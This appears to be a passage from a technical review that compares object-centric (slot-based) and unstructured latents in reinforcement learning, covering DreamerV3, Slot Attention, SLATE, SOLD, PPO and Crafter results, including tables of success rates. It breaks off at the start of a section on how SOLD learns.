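# The performance cost of object-centric latents in reinforcement learning

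## World models with and without separate objects

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

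$$R_t=\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{\tau}r_{t+\tau}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies slightly below 1.

In reinforcement learning from pixels, the agent observes an image. A 64 by 64 colour image is a list of 12,288 numbers, with no labels for which belong to a robot arm and which to the table. The agent has to learn what is in the image while it learns how to act, often from infrequent rewards. Most agents therefore compress the image into a latent, an internal vector or set of vectors, which the policy takes as input.

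A world model is a learned model that predicts how the environment will change, and what reward will follow, given the agent's actions. It can be used for imagination training, in which the policy is trained on trajectories that the world model generates. It can also be used for model predictive control, in which the agent simulates candidate action sequences, executes the first action of the best one, and plans again. Both can improve sample efficiency, which is how much the agent achieves for a given number of interactions with the real environment.

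An unstructured latent, also called holistic, monolithic or scene-centric, has no built-in division into objects. DreamerV3 is the usual reference point for this design. An object-centric latent consists of several vectors, each meant to describe one object or the background. Many object-centric designs use Slot Attention to produce these vectors.

### DreamerV3

DreamerV3 learns a world model and trains its policy on that model's predictions. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran it on more than 150 tasks, from simulated robots to Atari games and Minecraft, using the same settings for all of them.

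The model's state has two parts. A recurrent state $h_t$ serves as running memory, and a latent $z_t$ summarizes the current image $x_t$ in the light of that memory. Three functions connect them:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t)$$

The sequence model $f$ updates the memory from the old memory, the old latent and the last action $a_{t-1}$. The encoder $q$ uses the image to compute the new latent, while the dynamics predictor $p$ predicts that latent without the image. Once these predictions are good enough, the model can run forward without images, which is called imagination.

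The latent $z_t$ is a list of categorical variables, each of which takes one value from a fixed set of codes. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced this format in DreamerV2, the previous version, to replace continuous Gaussian variables. In DreamerV3, each variable has 16 possible codes in the 12-million-parameter model and 96 in the 400-million-parameter model, according to the earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). None of the variables is assigned to a particular object. The model learns what each code stands for during training, and information about one block's colour may be spread over many variables.

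The world model learns from replayed experience by minimizing

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}\Big]$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}=-\log p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\log p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\log p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t)$$

The prediction loss trains the model to reconstruct the image, the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues from the state. The dynamics loss trains the predictor to match the encoder's output. The representation loss is weaker and trains the encoder to produce latents that the predictor can match. Without a limit, these last two losses could make the latent perfectly predictable but empty, so each switches off once the mismatch falls below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits.

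Hafner and colleagues tested which training signals shape the latent by blocking either the gradients from reward and value prediction or the gradients from image reconstruction. Across 14 tasks, performance depended mainly on reconstruction. The original slot encoders also learn by reconstructing the image, so the two designs differ more in how they arrange information than in what they are trained to keep.

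Two further networks learn the behaviour. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return. From a state that the agent really visited, the actor samples an action, the world model predicts the next state and reward, and the loop runs for about 15 steps. The critic stands in for everything after that. The training target blends the two:

$$R^{\lambda}_t=r_t+\gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)v_t+\lambda R^{\lambda}_{t+1}\big),\qquad \lambda=0.95$$

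where $v_t$ is the critic's estimate. The actor then raises the probability of actions that did better than the critic expected, with a small bonus for staying random enough to explore. All this happens in latents, with no images drawn, which let DreamerV2 simulate 2,500 trajectories in parallel on a single GPU. In the real environment the actor picks each action directly from $h_t$ and $z_t$, with no lookahead.

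Replacing the recurrent network with a transformer leaves this design unstructured, because whole-scene latents still have no part reserved for a single object, such as a block. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists relatives of Dreamer that make this replacement, such as TransDreamer and STORM.

### Slot Attention

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, proposed a module that turns an image into $K$ vectors, the slots. A convolutional network first converts the image into $N$ feature vectors, one per location, with position information added. The slots start as random draws from a learned Gaussian distribution. The module then scores every location $i$ against every slot $j$ and normalizes:

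$$M=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\,k(\text{inputs})\,q(\text{slots})^{\top},\qquad \text{attn}_{i,j}=\frac{e^{M_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{M_{i,l}}}$$

Here $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into a common space of dimension $D$. The sum in the denominator runs over slots, so the attention weights at each location sum to 1 across slots. Attention usually normalizes only over locations, which would let every slot concentrate on the same block.

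A slot's share of a location can grow only if the other slots' combined share shrinks. If three slots have scores of 2, 0 and 0 for a location on a blue block, their shares are 79%, 11% and 11%. If the second slot's score rises to 2, the first slot's share drops to 47%, although its own score has not changed.

Each slot next collects a weighted mean of the features it won:

$$\text{update}_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{attn}_{i,j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}\text{attn}_{l,j}}\,v(\text{input}_i)$$

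with $v$ another learned linear map. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that decides how much of an old vector to overwrite, merges this update into the slot. The module runs the loop three times. Locatello and colleagues compare the procedure to soft k-means clustering, with slots as cluster centres, except that the similarity measure and the update rule are learned.

The model learns without object labels by reconstructing the original picture. A decoder turns each slot separately into a colour image and a mask. A softmax across slots converts the masks into mixing weights, and the model is trained to make the weighted sum of the colour images match the original.

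Slot Attention needs the competition between slots to separate objects well, because dividing a latent into several vectors is not enough. Locatello and colleagues compared the masks with the true objects using the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 100% for a perfect match. Slot Attention scored 98.8% on CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with simple solids, and 91.3% on Multi-dSprites, a set of flat coloured shapes. A variant that kept separate vectors but filled them with an ordinary feed-forward network scored about 60% on both.

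Competition between slots can also fail to separate objects cleanly. The review *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024) reports two faults that Zhang and colleagues identified: one object can be spread over several slots, and several slots can process similar inputs and hold the same averaged information.

For video, a successor called SAVi carries slots from one frame to the next, so that a slot tends to stay with its object. *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) builds an agent on SAVi that combines slots with Dreamer's imagination training. It runs three rounds of attention on the first frame and one on each later frame.

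### Why slots need a pooling network

Slots have no inherent order. Locatello and colleagues prove that shuffling the initial slots shuffles the output in the same way and changes nothing else. This is because all slots share one set of weights, so any slot can represent any object. The drawback is that a scene described by $K$ slots has $K!$ equivalent descriptions, or 5,040 for seven slots.

An ordinary policy network reads its input by position. If the seven slots were concatenated, the blue block might occupy numbers 1 to 128 in one episode and 513 to 640 in the next, and the network would have to learn the same thing separately for each position. Slot-based agents therefore put a pooling network between the slots and the policy, which combines the slots into a single vector that doesn't depend on their order. Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric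 Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, use a transformer encoder for this. They have to add a position code to each region when they give the same kind of network fixed image regions, but slots need none because each slot already contains whatever the agent must know about its object's location.

A common approach adds one learned vector that attends to all the slots and gathers the information needed for the decision. *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (2025) and *Slot-MPC* (2026) both compute the robot's action from such a vector. SOLD's Slot Aggregation Transformer applies the same approach to the whole history of slots, and its output goes to the reward predictor and critic as well as the actor.

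Pooling makes experiments harder to interpret. DreamerV3 has no pooling component, so when a slot agent does badly, the cause may be the pooling rather than the slots.

Mosbach and colleagues also compromise on slot order by learning the slots' starting values, which they found more stable than random starts. Locatello and colleagues had warned that giving each slot its own learned start prevents a model from handling more slots at test time than it trained with.

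### One scene in both designs

A robot arm might, for example, have to push whichever of four blocks differs in colour from the rest. In one episode, three blocks are green and one is blue. In the next, the odd one may be a red block among yellow ones, so the agent cannot solve the task with a rule such as "go to blue".

In DreamerV3, the encoder turns the frame into one list of codes, which is combined with the recurrent state. Together they encode the arm's pose and the four blocks' positions and colours, at least to the extent that the decoder needs them to reconstruct the frame. The actor, a three-layer feed-forward network, receives all of this at once and has to recover the colours, find the block without a match, recover that block's position and relate it to the gripper. Four blocks make six pairs to compare, and weights trained to compare one pair do not automatically work for another.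 The task is still possible. Reward gradients also shape the latent, so the world model could learn to encode "the odd one is on the left", which the actor would then only have to read.

With slots, the same frame ideally becomes six filled vectors, one each for the background, the arm and every block, and any spare slot stays empty. Mosbach and colleagues show a similar decomposition, with one slot for the background, one for the arm, one for the target marker and five for blocks. But in another of their scenes, three slots hold different parts of the robot. Each block's colour and position are stored in a vector of the same format, so attention in the pooling network can apply one learned comparison to all pairs. The blue block's slot matches no other block's, and it also contains the blue block's position.

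Even in the ideal case, the pooling network must ignore the background and the arm, and separate colour from shape and position within each slot. Yoon and colleagues included a dedicated task for this last step, because separating objects cleanly does not guarantee that their properties are easy to extract.

The two kinds of model also predict differently. When the arm pushes the blue block, DreamerV3 updates the entire state through one function. A slot-based world model can apply the same function to every slot and let slots influence one another, so that the arm's motion changes the block it touches but not the three green ones. In SOLD, one type of attention follows each slot through time and another relates all slots within a frame. SOLD also predicts a single next set of slots, while DreamerV3 samples from a distribution. Comparing the two agents therefore tests these differences in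 prediction as well as the effect of representing objects separately.

### Arguments for a gain and for a loss

The most general reason to expect slots to help is that objects share dynamics. If a model uses one function to predict how every block moves, a frame with four blocks gives it four examples, and it need not learn separately about pushes on the left and on the right. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) bases the case on physical structure: objects persist, interact locally and can be manipulated independently.

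The argument from comparison has the best early support. Yoon and colleagues, using an agent without a world model, and Mosbach and colleagues, using SOLD, both saw their clearest gains on odd-one-out tasks like the one above. The argument from recombination is that an agent trained on blue cubes and red balls should be able to handle a blue ball, and perhaps six objects after training on four, because the parts of the description stay the same.

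However, the slot encoder can be a bottleneck, because the policy cannot use anything the encoder fails to capture. The encoder often learns before the agent does, from frames produced by random actions, and in some agents it then stays frozen. Mosbach and colleagues show the problem in a task where a robot must lift blocks, which random actions rarely do. With a frozen encoder, a green target cube disappears from the reconstruction as it leaves the table. Fine-tuning the encoder during training, as SOLD does, fixes the reconstruction. DreamerV3 avoids the problem because its encoder keeps learning from whatever the current policy encounters.

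The encoder can also group pixels wrongly. In another lifting scene from *SOLD*, the frozen encoder merged a blue block with the blue parts of the arm. An error like this would make the agent fail the odd-one-out task, because the block it has to find would no longer have its own slot. The problem gets worse beyond toy scenes. Kim writes that dividing a scene into entities may fail with clutter, deformable objects and fluids, and adds that what an agent needs to control does not always correspond to an object.

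Any world model drifts because imagination feeds its predictions back in as inputs, so errors may compound. In a slot model, two slots may also swap objects, or a block may fade into its neighbour, and every later comparison then uses the wrong objects. To counter this, SOLD trains its dynamics model on that model's own imperfect predictions. Mosbach and colleagues show predictions in which the blocks stay separate for 50 frames, well beyond the 15 steps used in imagination, although these are selected examples from a simulator.

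Sharp masks and accurate videos are evidence about the world model, but only the return measures how well the agent acts. Kim argues from established theory that a latent can be sufficient to predict observations and still lose distinctions that affect which action is best.

### Kinds of cost

Performance cost here means the gap in return at an equal interaction budget. If $J(n)$ is the average return after $n$ interactions with the environment, then

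$$C(n)=J_{\text{unstructured}}(n)-J_{\text{object-centric}}(n)$$

A positive value is a cost of object structure, and a negative value is a gain. Researchers often report a success rate or game score instead of the return, and the same definition applies. The sign can change with $n$, since an agent that learns faster may still end up with lower performance. Small gaps are weak evidence because Yoon and colleagues and Mosbach and colleagues each averaged over three random seeds.

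Lost generalization is the drop in an agent's return under distribution shift, when the test scene differs from the training scenes in colours, shapes or number of objects. It is separate from the agent's return on the training scenes. A slot agent could score lower than DreamerV3 on the training scenes and still lose less return when the scene changes, and averaging the two results would hide both differences.

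An equal interaction budget also doesn't control for the other resources used to train an agent, most obviously compute, which can raise return. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 scores higher with a larger network and with more training updates per interaction, so a fair comparison has to match or at least report both. In their preprint, a DreamerV3 run takes 0.1 GPU-days on the short Atari benchmark of 400,000 frames and 7.7 GPU-days on the full one of 200 million.

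Pretraining data is easier to overlook. SOLD trains SAVi on about one million frames from random episodes before the agent starts to learn, which is two and a half times the total budget of the short Atari benchmark. These frames carry no reward, but they come from the same environment, so Mosbach and colleagues rightly shift SOLD's learning curves to account for them.

Some methods also need human labels. FOCUS, an object-centric world model for robot manipulation, learns its objects from ground-truth segmentation masks, which a simulator provides automatically but a real camera does not. SOLD needs no labels, but its number of slots has to be chosen for each environment and ranges from 2 to 10. DreamerV3 has no equivalent setting.

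### The interpretability tax

One reason to want object structure is that it might make a model easier for people to read. The interpretability tax, which includes performance cost, is what a developer gives up in reward, data, compute or labour by using a more readable model.

The LessWrong post *Interpretability isn’t Free* argues that making a language model of fixed size and architecture more interpretable should reduce its performance, because the model already represents more concepts than it has neurons. Its author was not confident in this conclusion. The post also quotes the writer Gwern, who asks whether methods that make a network look simple hide its real computation.

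A more formal version treats interpretability as a restriction on learning. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020), the learner must choose from a subset $\mathcal H_I$ of all the models $\mathcal H$ it could otherwise use. The best model in a subset cannot beat the best model overall:

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H_I}\text{loss}(h)\;\ge\;\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\text{loss}(h)$$

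This does not prove that slots must lower return. The inequality applies to the best available model, which an agent with limited data seldom finds, and a restriction that fits the world can bring the agent closer to it. Slot agents are also not a subset of DreamerV3 models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin reports that she had yet to find a high-stakes application that required a fully black-box model. Her paper is about prediction for human decisions, which is very different from control from pixels, but her experience is reason enough not to assume a performance loss.

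Making a model easier to interpret can increase computing time instead of reducing accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared methods for building decision trees and found that one of them, GOSDT, produces much sparser and more readable trees but takes up to a hundred times as much computing time.

Calling a performance loss a tax assumes that the model is more readable in return, and having slots does not show that it is. A slot in SOLD is a vector of 128 numbers. Its mask shows which pixels the slot redraws, but the policy may rely on something in the vector that the mask does not reveal. Mosbach and colleagues also map the actor's attention, which in their example falls mainly on the robot and the green target cube, with little on the distractor blocks. The map shows where the actor draws information from, but not how it uses that information. A stronger test would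 ask people to predict the agent's next action from the slots, or to find the cause of a failure, and compare them with people who see only DreamerV3's outputs. DreamerV3 can also be inspected, since its decoder turns imagined states back into video.

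## Pretrained slot encoders for a model-free agent

The simplest way to test whether slots help an agent is to leave out the world model. A model-free agent learns from the real environment without simulating the future, so if it does badly with slots, errors in predicting those slots can't be the reason. Yoon and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind. They kept the learning algorithm fixed, trained agents with 11 different image encoders, and compared these agents with one that receives the true properties of every object.

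### The encoders

Some of the encoders learn end to end from reward, together with the policy. The others learn from a million images before the agent starts.

Four encoders compress the image into a single vector, so their latents are unstructured. One is an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) trained end to end. The other three are pretrained: a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes the image as 256 numbers and reconstructs it from them; a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden patches and whose summary vector serves as the latent; and SLATE-CNN, which condenses features from a pretrained slot model.

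Two encoders keep a grid of vectors, one per image region, without grouping the regions into objects. The grid comes from a CNN trained end to end in CNNFeat and from the masked autoencoder in MAE-Patch.

The remaining five encoders are object-centric. MultiCNNs runs several CNNs in parallel and trains them end to end. Slot Attention and a larger version of it, along with IODINE and SLATE, are pretrained. IODINE is an older method that refines its object vectors over repeated passes.

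SLATE comes from *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* by Singh, Deng and Ahn (2021). It keeps the Slot Attention encoder but replaces the decoder that draws each slot separately. Singh and colleagues argue that such a decoder has to be weak, because a strong one would let a single slot describe the whole image, but that a weak decoder blurs detail. SLATE instead converts the image into a grid of discrete codes, and a transformer predicts each code from the slots and the previous codes. SLATE's slots are therefore trained to be read by a transformer, which may matter for the results below.

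The comparison agent receives each object's properties instead of images. In the flat scenes, these are five numbers per object: indices for colour, shape and size, and two coordinates. The agent's score indicates how hard a task is once perception is solved.

### How PPO trains the policy

All the agents learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The agent plays for a few thousand steps with its current policy. Like DreamerV3's actor, it then learns to favour actions that did better than its critic expected. The advantage $\hat A_t$ is how much better an action did than the critic expected, and it is negative if the action did worse.

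Agents save data by making several updates on the same batch of experience, but this can push the policy so far that it breaks. PPO limits the push. Let $\rho_t$ be the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's probability. PPO maximizes

$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the old policy moved left with probability 0.50 and the move turned out well. With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.60. If the move turned out badly, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.40. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values, it still counts changes that make it worse. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random play is 0 and the best result is 1, Schulman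 and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it.

In the main experiments, a small feed-forward network (MLP) processes the single-vector encodings, while a transformer pools the grids and the slots.

### The tasks

Four of the five tasks take place in flat scenes of coloured shapes, where the agent is a red circle that moves up, down, left or right. Yoon and colleagues kept these scenes simple so that slot encoders could separate the objects and poor segmentation would not determine the results.

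- **Object Goal.** The agent must reach a blue square without touching any other object.
- **Object Interaction.** The agent must push the blue square into a corner. It cannot push two objects at once, so it has to plan a route around the others.
- **Object Comparison.** The agent must reach the one object that has no duplicate, such as a green square among blue triangles and blue squares that each appear more than once.
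- **Property Comparison.** The agent must reach the object with a unique colour or a unique shape.

The fifth task, Object Reaching, uses a simulated robot with three fingers, only one of which moves. That finger has to touch a blue cube before touching any other cube. The agent gets no joint readings and must learn to control the finger from images.

Every task gives a reward only on success, and touching the wrong object ends the episode in every task except Object Interaction. Each agent trained for 2 million steps with three random seeds.

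### Results on the flat tasks

| Encoder | Latent | Object Goal | Object Interaction | Object Comparison | Property Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True object properties | – | 97.4% | 79.5% | 97.3% | 96.8% |
| CNN, end to end | single vector | 98.7% | 78.4% | 22.5% | 23.2% |
| VAE | single vector | 67.4% | 34.0% | 38.6% | 38.7% |
| MAE summary | single vector | 44.8% | 12.9% | 20.9% | 20.6% |
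| SLATE-CNN | single vector | 90.5% | 40.9% | 24.9% | 23.0% |
| CNNFeat, end to end | regions | 97.6% | 29.1% | 19.2% | 18.9% |
| MAE-Patch | regions | 90.1% | 4.9% | 21.6% | 21.9% |
| MultiCNNs, end to end | object-centric | 97.4% | 49.0% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| SLATE | object-centric | 98.5% | 78.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Slot Attention | object-centric | 98.3% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 94.7% |
| Slot Attention, large | object-centric | 98.6% | 4.7% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
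| IODINE | object-centric | 91.6% | 0.3% | 69.8% | 62.4% |

The designs differ little on Object Goal. Nine of the 11 encoders exceed 80%, and the plain CNN does as well as the best slot encoders. The target is always a blue square, so the CNN can learn to detect it without representing the other shapes as separate objects.

On Object Interaction, only SLATE and the end-to-end CNN come close to the agent given the true object properties. That agent stops near 80% because some random layouts have no solution, for instance when other objects block every path. The other pretrained slot encoders fail almost completely. The measured performance loss relative to the CNN therefore depends on the choice of slot encoder, with a loss of 78 percentage points for Slot Attention and none for SLATE.

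Slots have a clear advantage on the comparison tasks. Touching one of the four objects at random would succeed about a quarter of the time, and the CNN and both region encoders do no better than that. SLATE and both versions of Slot Attention score between 94.7% and 98.0%. The region encoders also divide the image into parts and use a transformer, so dividing the image is not enough to solve these tasks. A region can contain half of one object or pieces of two.

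The VAE's scores help rule out the possibility that the CNN fails because rare rewards give it too little training signal, rather than because it lacks structure. Like the slot encoders, the VAE learned by reconstructing the same kind of unlabelled images, but it reached only about 39%. The comparison is not a perfect control because the VAE's vector went through an MLP.

Sample efficiency differed between tasks in the same way. On the comparison tasks, slot agents needed fewer steps than the end-to-end agents. On Object Interaction, SLATE needed more steps than the CNN, and the gap was much larger in wall-clock time because SLATE uses more computation per image. IODINE was so slow that Yoon and colleagues plotted it separately.

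The advantage on comparisons is also limited. When objects varied in size as well as colour and shape, no agent solved Property Comparison within 2 million steps, not even the one given the true object properties.

### The role of the pooling network

Yoon and colleagues then replaced the transformer that pools SLATE's slots with an MLP:

| SLATE with | Object Goal | Object Interaction | Object Comparison | Property Comparison |
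|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer pooling | 98.5% | 78.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| MLP pooling | 90.0% | 3.0% | 23.8% | 22.9% |

Both rows use the same slots, but the agent goes from solving or nearly solving three of the four tasks to failing them. The likely reason is that the MLP is sensitive to slot order. Performance on Object Goal holds up, probably because finding one familiar object doesn't require comparing slots.

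On Object Comparison, only slots combined with a transformer score above chance. Slots with an MLP score 23.8%, MAE patches with a transformer score 21.6%, and a CNN vector with an MLP scores 22.5%. Because slots and the transformer help on this task only when used together, no part of the gain can be credited to either one alone.

In the Object Interaction task, the choice of pooling can make a representation's score very misleading. The agent with true object properties scores 79.5% with an MLP, the result in the main table, but 2.7% with a transformer, even though it still receives the exact position and colour of every object. SLATE shows the opposite pattern. The large Slot Attention model does badly with both kinds of pooling that Yoon and colleagues took from their main design or from earlier work on relations. Its best result, 27.3%, comes from Deep Sets, a simpler network that processes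 each object separately before combining them.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that SLATE's transformer decoder makes its slots compatible with a transformer policy. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because SLATE also differs from Slot Attention in other ways, including its discrete image codes. Rewards on Object Interaction are also especially rare. An agent that seldom pushes the square into the corner by accident has little to learn from, so a small difference early in training could determine whether a run succeeds or scores zero.

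In Property Comparison, replacing the transformer with Deep Sets lowers SLATE's score from 98.0% to 51.3%. An agent given the true object properties still reaches 88.0% with Deep Sets, because it receives colour and shape as separate numbers. SLATE's slots separate the objects but mix each object's properties within a vector, and the transformer seems to untangle them.

Ugadiarov, Vorobyov and Panov (2023) found a similar dependence in *Relational Object-Centric Actor-Critic*, using a different learning algorithm. When they averaged SLATE's slots into a single vector, pretraining significantly improved performance only on a relatively simple grid-world task. A graph network that exchanges information between every pair of slots beat all the unstructured versions of that agent. They also fed concatenated slots to DreamerV3, which then did worse than ordinary DreamerV3 on every task. Adding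 slots to an agent designed for one vector can therefore lower its performance without showing much about the value of object structure.

### New numbers, colours and shapes

On the comparison tasks, slots let an agent cope with more objects than it trained on. When SLATE, trained with four objects, was tested with six, its score fell from 95.0% to 92.3% on Object Comparison and from 92.7% to 91.3% on Property Comparison. The agent given true object properties generalized almost as well.

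But the CNN generalizes just as well on the tasks it can do. On Object Goal with six objects instead of four, the CNN scored 91.0% and SLATE scored 90.7%. With one extra object on Object Interaction, the CNN lost 2 points and SLATE lost almost 5.

A separate experiment on Object Goal appears to conflict with this result. With six objects in the scene, the CNN scored 74.6% and SLATE 95.0%. The results probably differ because these agents also trained with six objects. If so, the extra objects made the task harder for the CNN to learn, even though a CNN trained in simpler scenes could handle them afterwards. The VAE's score fell more, from 99.9% with one object to 68.6% with three, which fits the idea that it is hard to represent several objects separately in a single fixed vector.

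Unseen colours are a harder test. On Object Goal and Object Interaction, Yoon and colleagues recoloured only the objects that the agent should avoid, and most agents barely changed. On the comparison tasks, every object could take a new colour, and all the successful agents lost a great deal:

| Encoder | Object Comparison, familiar colours | Two new colours | Property Comparison, familiar colours | Two new colours |
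|---|---|---|---|---|
| True object properties | 93.3% | 18.3% | 94.3% | 29.3% |
| SLATE | 95.0% | 64.7% | 92.7% | 59.0% |
| Slot Attention | 93.7% | 37.7% | 92.0% | 35.7% |
| Slot Attention, large | 93.0% | 65.0% | 95.7% | 44.3% |
| CNN | 20.7% | 20.3% | 26.3% | 22.0% |

The agent with true object properties collapses because it receives colour as an integer index, and its training included only the indices for blue and green. The indices for cyan and pink are new to its network and don't indicate what the colours look like. Slots are computed from the image, so a new colour can at least produce a vector that resembles familiar ones. The slot agents' lead over this agent is therefore partly due to the integer encoding. The CNN's steady score isn't a sign of robustness, since it performed at chance level from the start.

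New shapes caused similar losses. SLATE fell to 44.7% on Object Comparison when both shapes were new. MultiCNNs stayed near 50%. Yoon and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had been using colour alone.

Much of this loss probably arises in the policy rather than the encoder. Yoon and colleagues gave an agent a SLATE encoder that had never seen cyan, pink or the new shapes, then trained the agent on scenes made only of them. It reached 96.3% on Object Comparison and 90.0% on Property Comparison. The encoder could separate unfamiliar objects well enough, although its reconstructions were imperfect. In the earlier test, the agent failed to transfer a comparison rule learned on blue and green. Training with only two colours did little to encourage a general rule for "different".

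### The robot task

On Object Reaching, Yoon and colleagues compared SLATE with the end-to-end CNN, the VAE and the agent with true object properties. SLATE learned fastest and converged to the highest success rate, even though its segmentation was poor. It sometimes split objects between slots and did not accurately capture the robot's finger.

Good segmentation may matter little here because the task doesn't require comparing cubes. The agent needs the rough positions of the blue cube, the finger and the obstacles. If two slots share a cube, the transformer can still combine the information from both. Segmentation could matter more for planning with slots, because a model that predicts future slots has to predict each fragment's movement correctly.

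The flat tasks also show a weak link between segmentation and control. Across the four pretrained slot encoders, higher segmentation scores went with lower success, mainly because SLATE had the lowest score and the best overall control. But the scores all lay between 0.91 and 0.94, so this only shows that small differences in good segmentation don't predict success. In Object Interaction, a separate network could recover object positions slightly better from the large Slot Attention model than from SLATE, yet the agent using Slot Attention succeeded in 4.7% of episodes and the one using SLATE in 78.7%. The Slot Attention agent did not learn to use the position information in its slots.

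The robot result is fragile, though. The benefit of object structure should not depend on the objects' colours, but the agent performed poorly when Ugadiarov and colleagues repeated the task with a violet target and orange, yellow and cyan obstacles. They had trained a new SLATE encoder for these colours and kept Yoon and colleagues' settings for the agent. They attribute the poor performance to the agent's sensitivity to the quality of the encoder and suggest training SLATE for longer.

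### Limits of the comparison

The flat scenes have few objects, plain backgrounds and no occlusion during the tasks. This helps isolate the effect of slots, but it makes the results close to a best case for the encoders. The pretraining data, which comes from random scenes or random actions, also covers everything the agent will later see. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that this does not always hold, and SOLD's block-lifting task is one exception.

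The step count leaves out the million pretraining images. On the flat tasks, these add only a modest amount of data, because all four share one set of randomly generated scenes. On the robot task, the images come from a random policy acting in the environment, so a strict count would shift SLATE's learning curve by a million steps, half the number the agent trains for. That could overturn the claim about sample efficiency on this task. The extra data is less likely to explain the results on the comparison tasks, where the pretrained VAE and MAE had the same advantage and still failed.

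The largest omission from the baselines is DreamerV3. PPO with a CNN is a much weaker unstructured baseline because it learns its latent from reward alone and reuses little past experience. Beating it does not show that a slot agent would also beat DreamerV3. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) later included DreamerV3 in its Object Reaching experiments.

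### A harder game: Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The player gathers resources, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights off zombies, and sees only a small part of a large map. The benchmark has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. Its score averages their success rates on a logarithmic scale, so raising the success rate for diamonds from 0% to 5% adds over 30 times as much to that average as raising the rate for wood from 90% to 95%.

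Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) built two PPO agents for Crafter in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game Crafter*. They call both object-centric, but neither has a pretrained slot encoder, and both learn from reward alone. The self-attention agent relates image patches to one another and combines the result into one learned vector. The cross-attention agent has eight learned vectors that each attend to the patches, without the competition that defines Slot Attention.

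After a million steps, averaged over ten seeds, the scores were:

| Agent | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| PPO with CNN, earlier published result | 4.6 |
| DreamerV2, earlier published result | 10.0 |
| PPO with CNN, tuned | 10.3 |
| PPO with a CNN that keeps full image resolution | 11.6 |
| The same CNN with recurrent memory | 12.1 |
| Self-attention agent | 11.1 |
| Cross-attention agent | 10.0 |

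Tuning a few settings more than doubled PPO's score, a larger effect than any architecture change in the table. The fairest comparison for the self-attention agent is the full-resolution CNN without memory, which has the same convolutional layers. The self-attention agent scores 0.5 lower, within the variation between seeds. Stanić and colleagues tuned these settings on the plain CNN and reused them for all the other PPO agents, so the attention agents may have been at a slight disadvantage.

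Stanić and colleagues found that making the vectors of the cross-attention agent more like real slots lowered its score. Adding competition between the vectors reduced it from 10.0 to 7.1, and letting them attend to individual pixels instead of patches gave 6.9. The researchers suspect that an agent attending to pixels first has to discover which ones belong together, whereas Crafter's objects are all the same size and already fit neatly into patches. The ablation doesn't establish that competition itself is harmful, because adding standard layer normalization lowered the score even more, to 4.1. The lack of a reconstruction loss to teach the agent what an object is may also have lowered its scores, which would be consistent with the gap in the flat tasks between MultiCNNs, trained from reward, and the pretrained slots.

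In one set of tests, Stanić and colleagues changed the appearance of trees, cows, zombies and other objects between training and testing. When the agents had seen these variants in only 3% of cases during training, the self-attention agent fell from 10.3 to 9.3, while the full-resolution CNN fell from 11.8 to 7.7. With no exposure, the two scored 8.0 and 7.7, a difference well within the noise.

In the other set, the number of resources and enemies changed. The self-attention agent had the best average test score, 11.1 against 10.2 for the full-resolution CNN. It had also scored higher in the training environments, 14.5 against 13.1, so its average drop was slightly larger. Its advantage with new numbers of objects therefore came from learning more during training, particularly in worlds with plentiful resources. The cross-attention agent, which is more like a slot model than the self-attention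 agent is, averaged 8.9 in the same tests.

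## SOLD against DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on robot tasks

In the experiments with pretrained encoders, the main unstructured baseline was PPO with a small CNN. Mosbach and colleagues compared SOLD with stronger baselines, the leading world-model agents DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on eight simulated robot tasks. Like DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 has an unstructured latent, but it learns to predict rewards and values from that latent without reconstructing images. It chooses actions by model predictive control.

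### How SOLD learns

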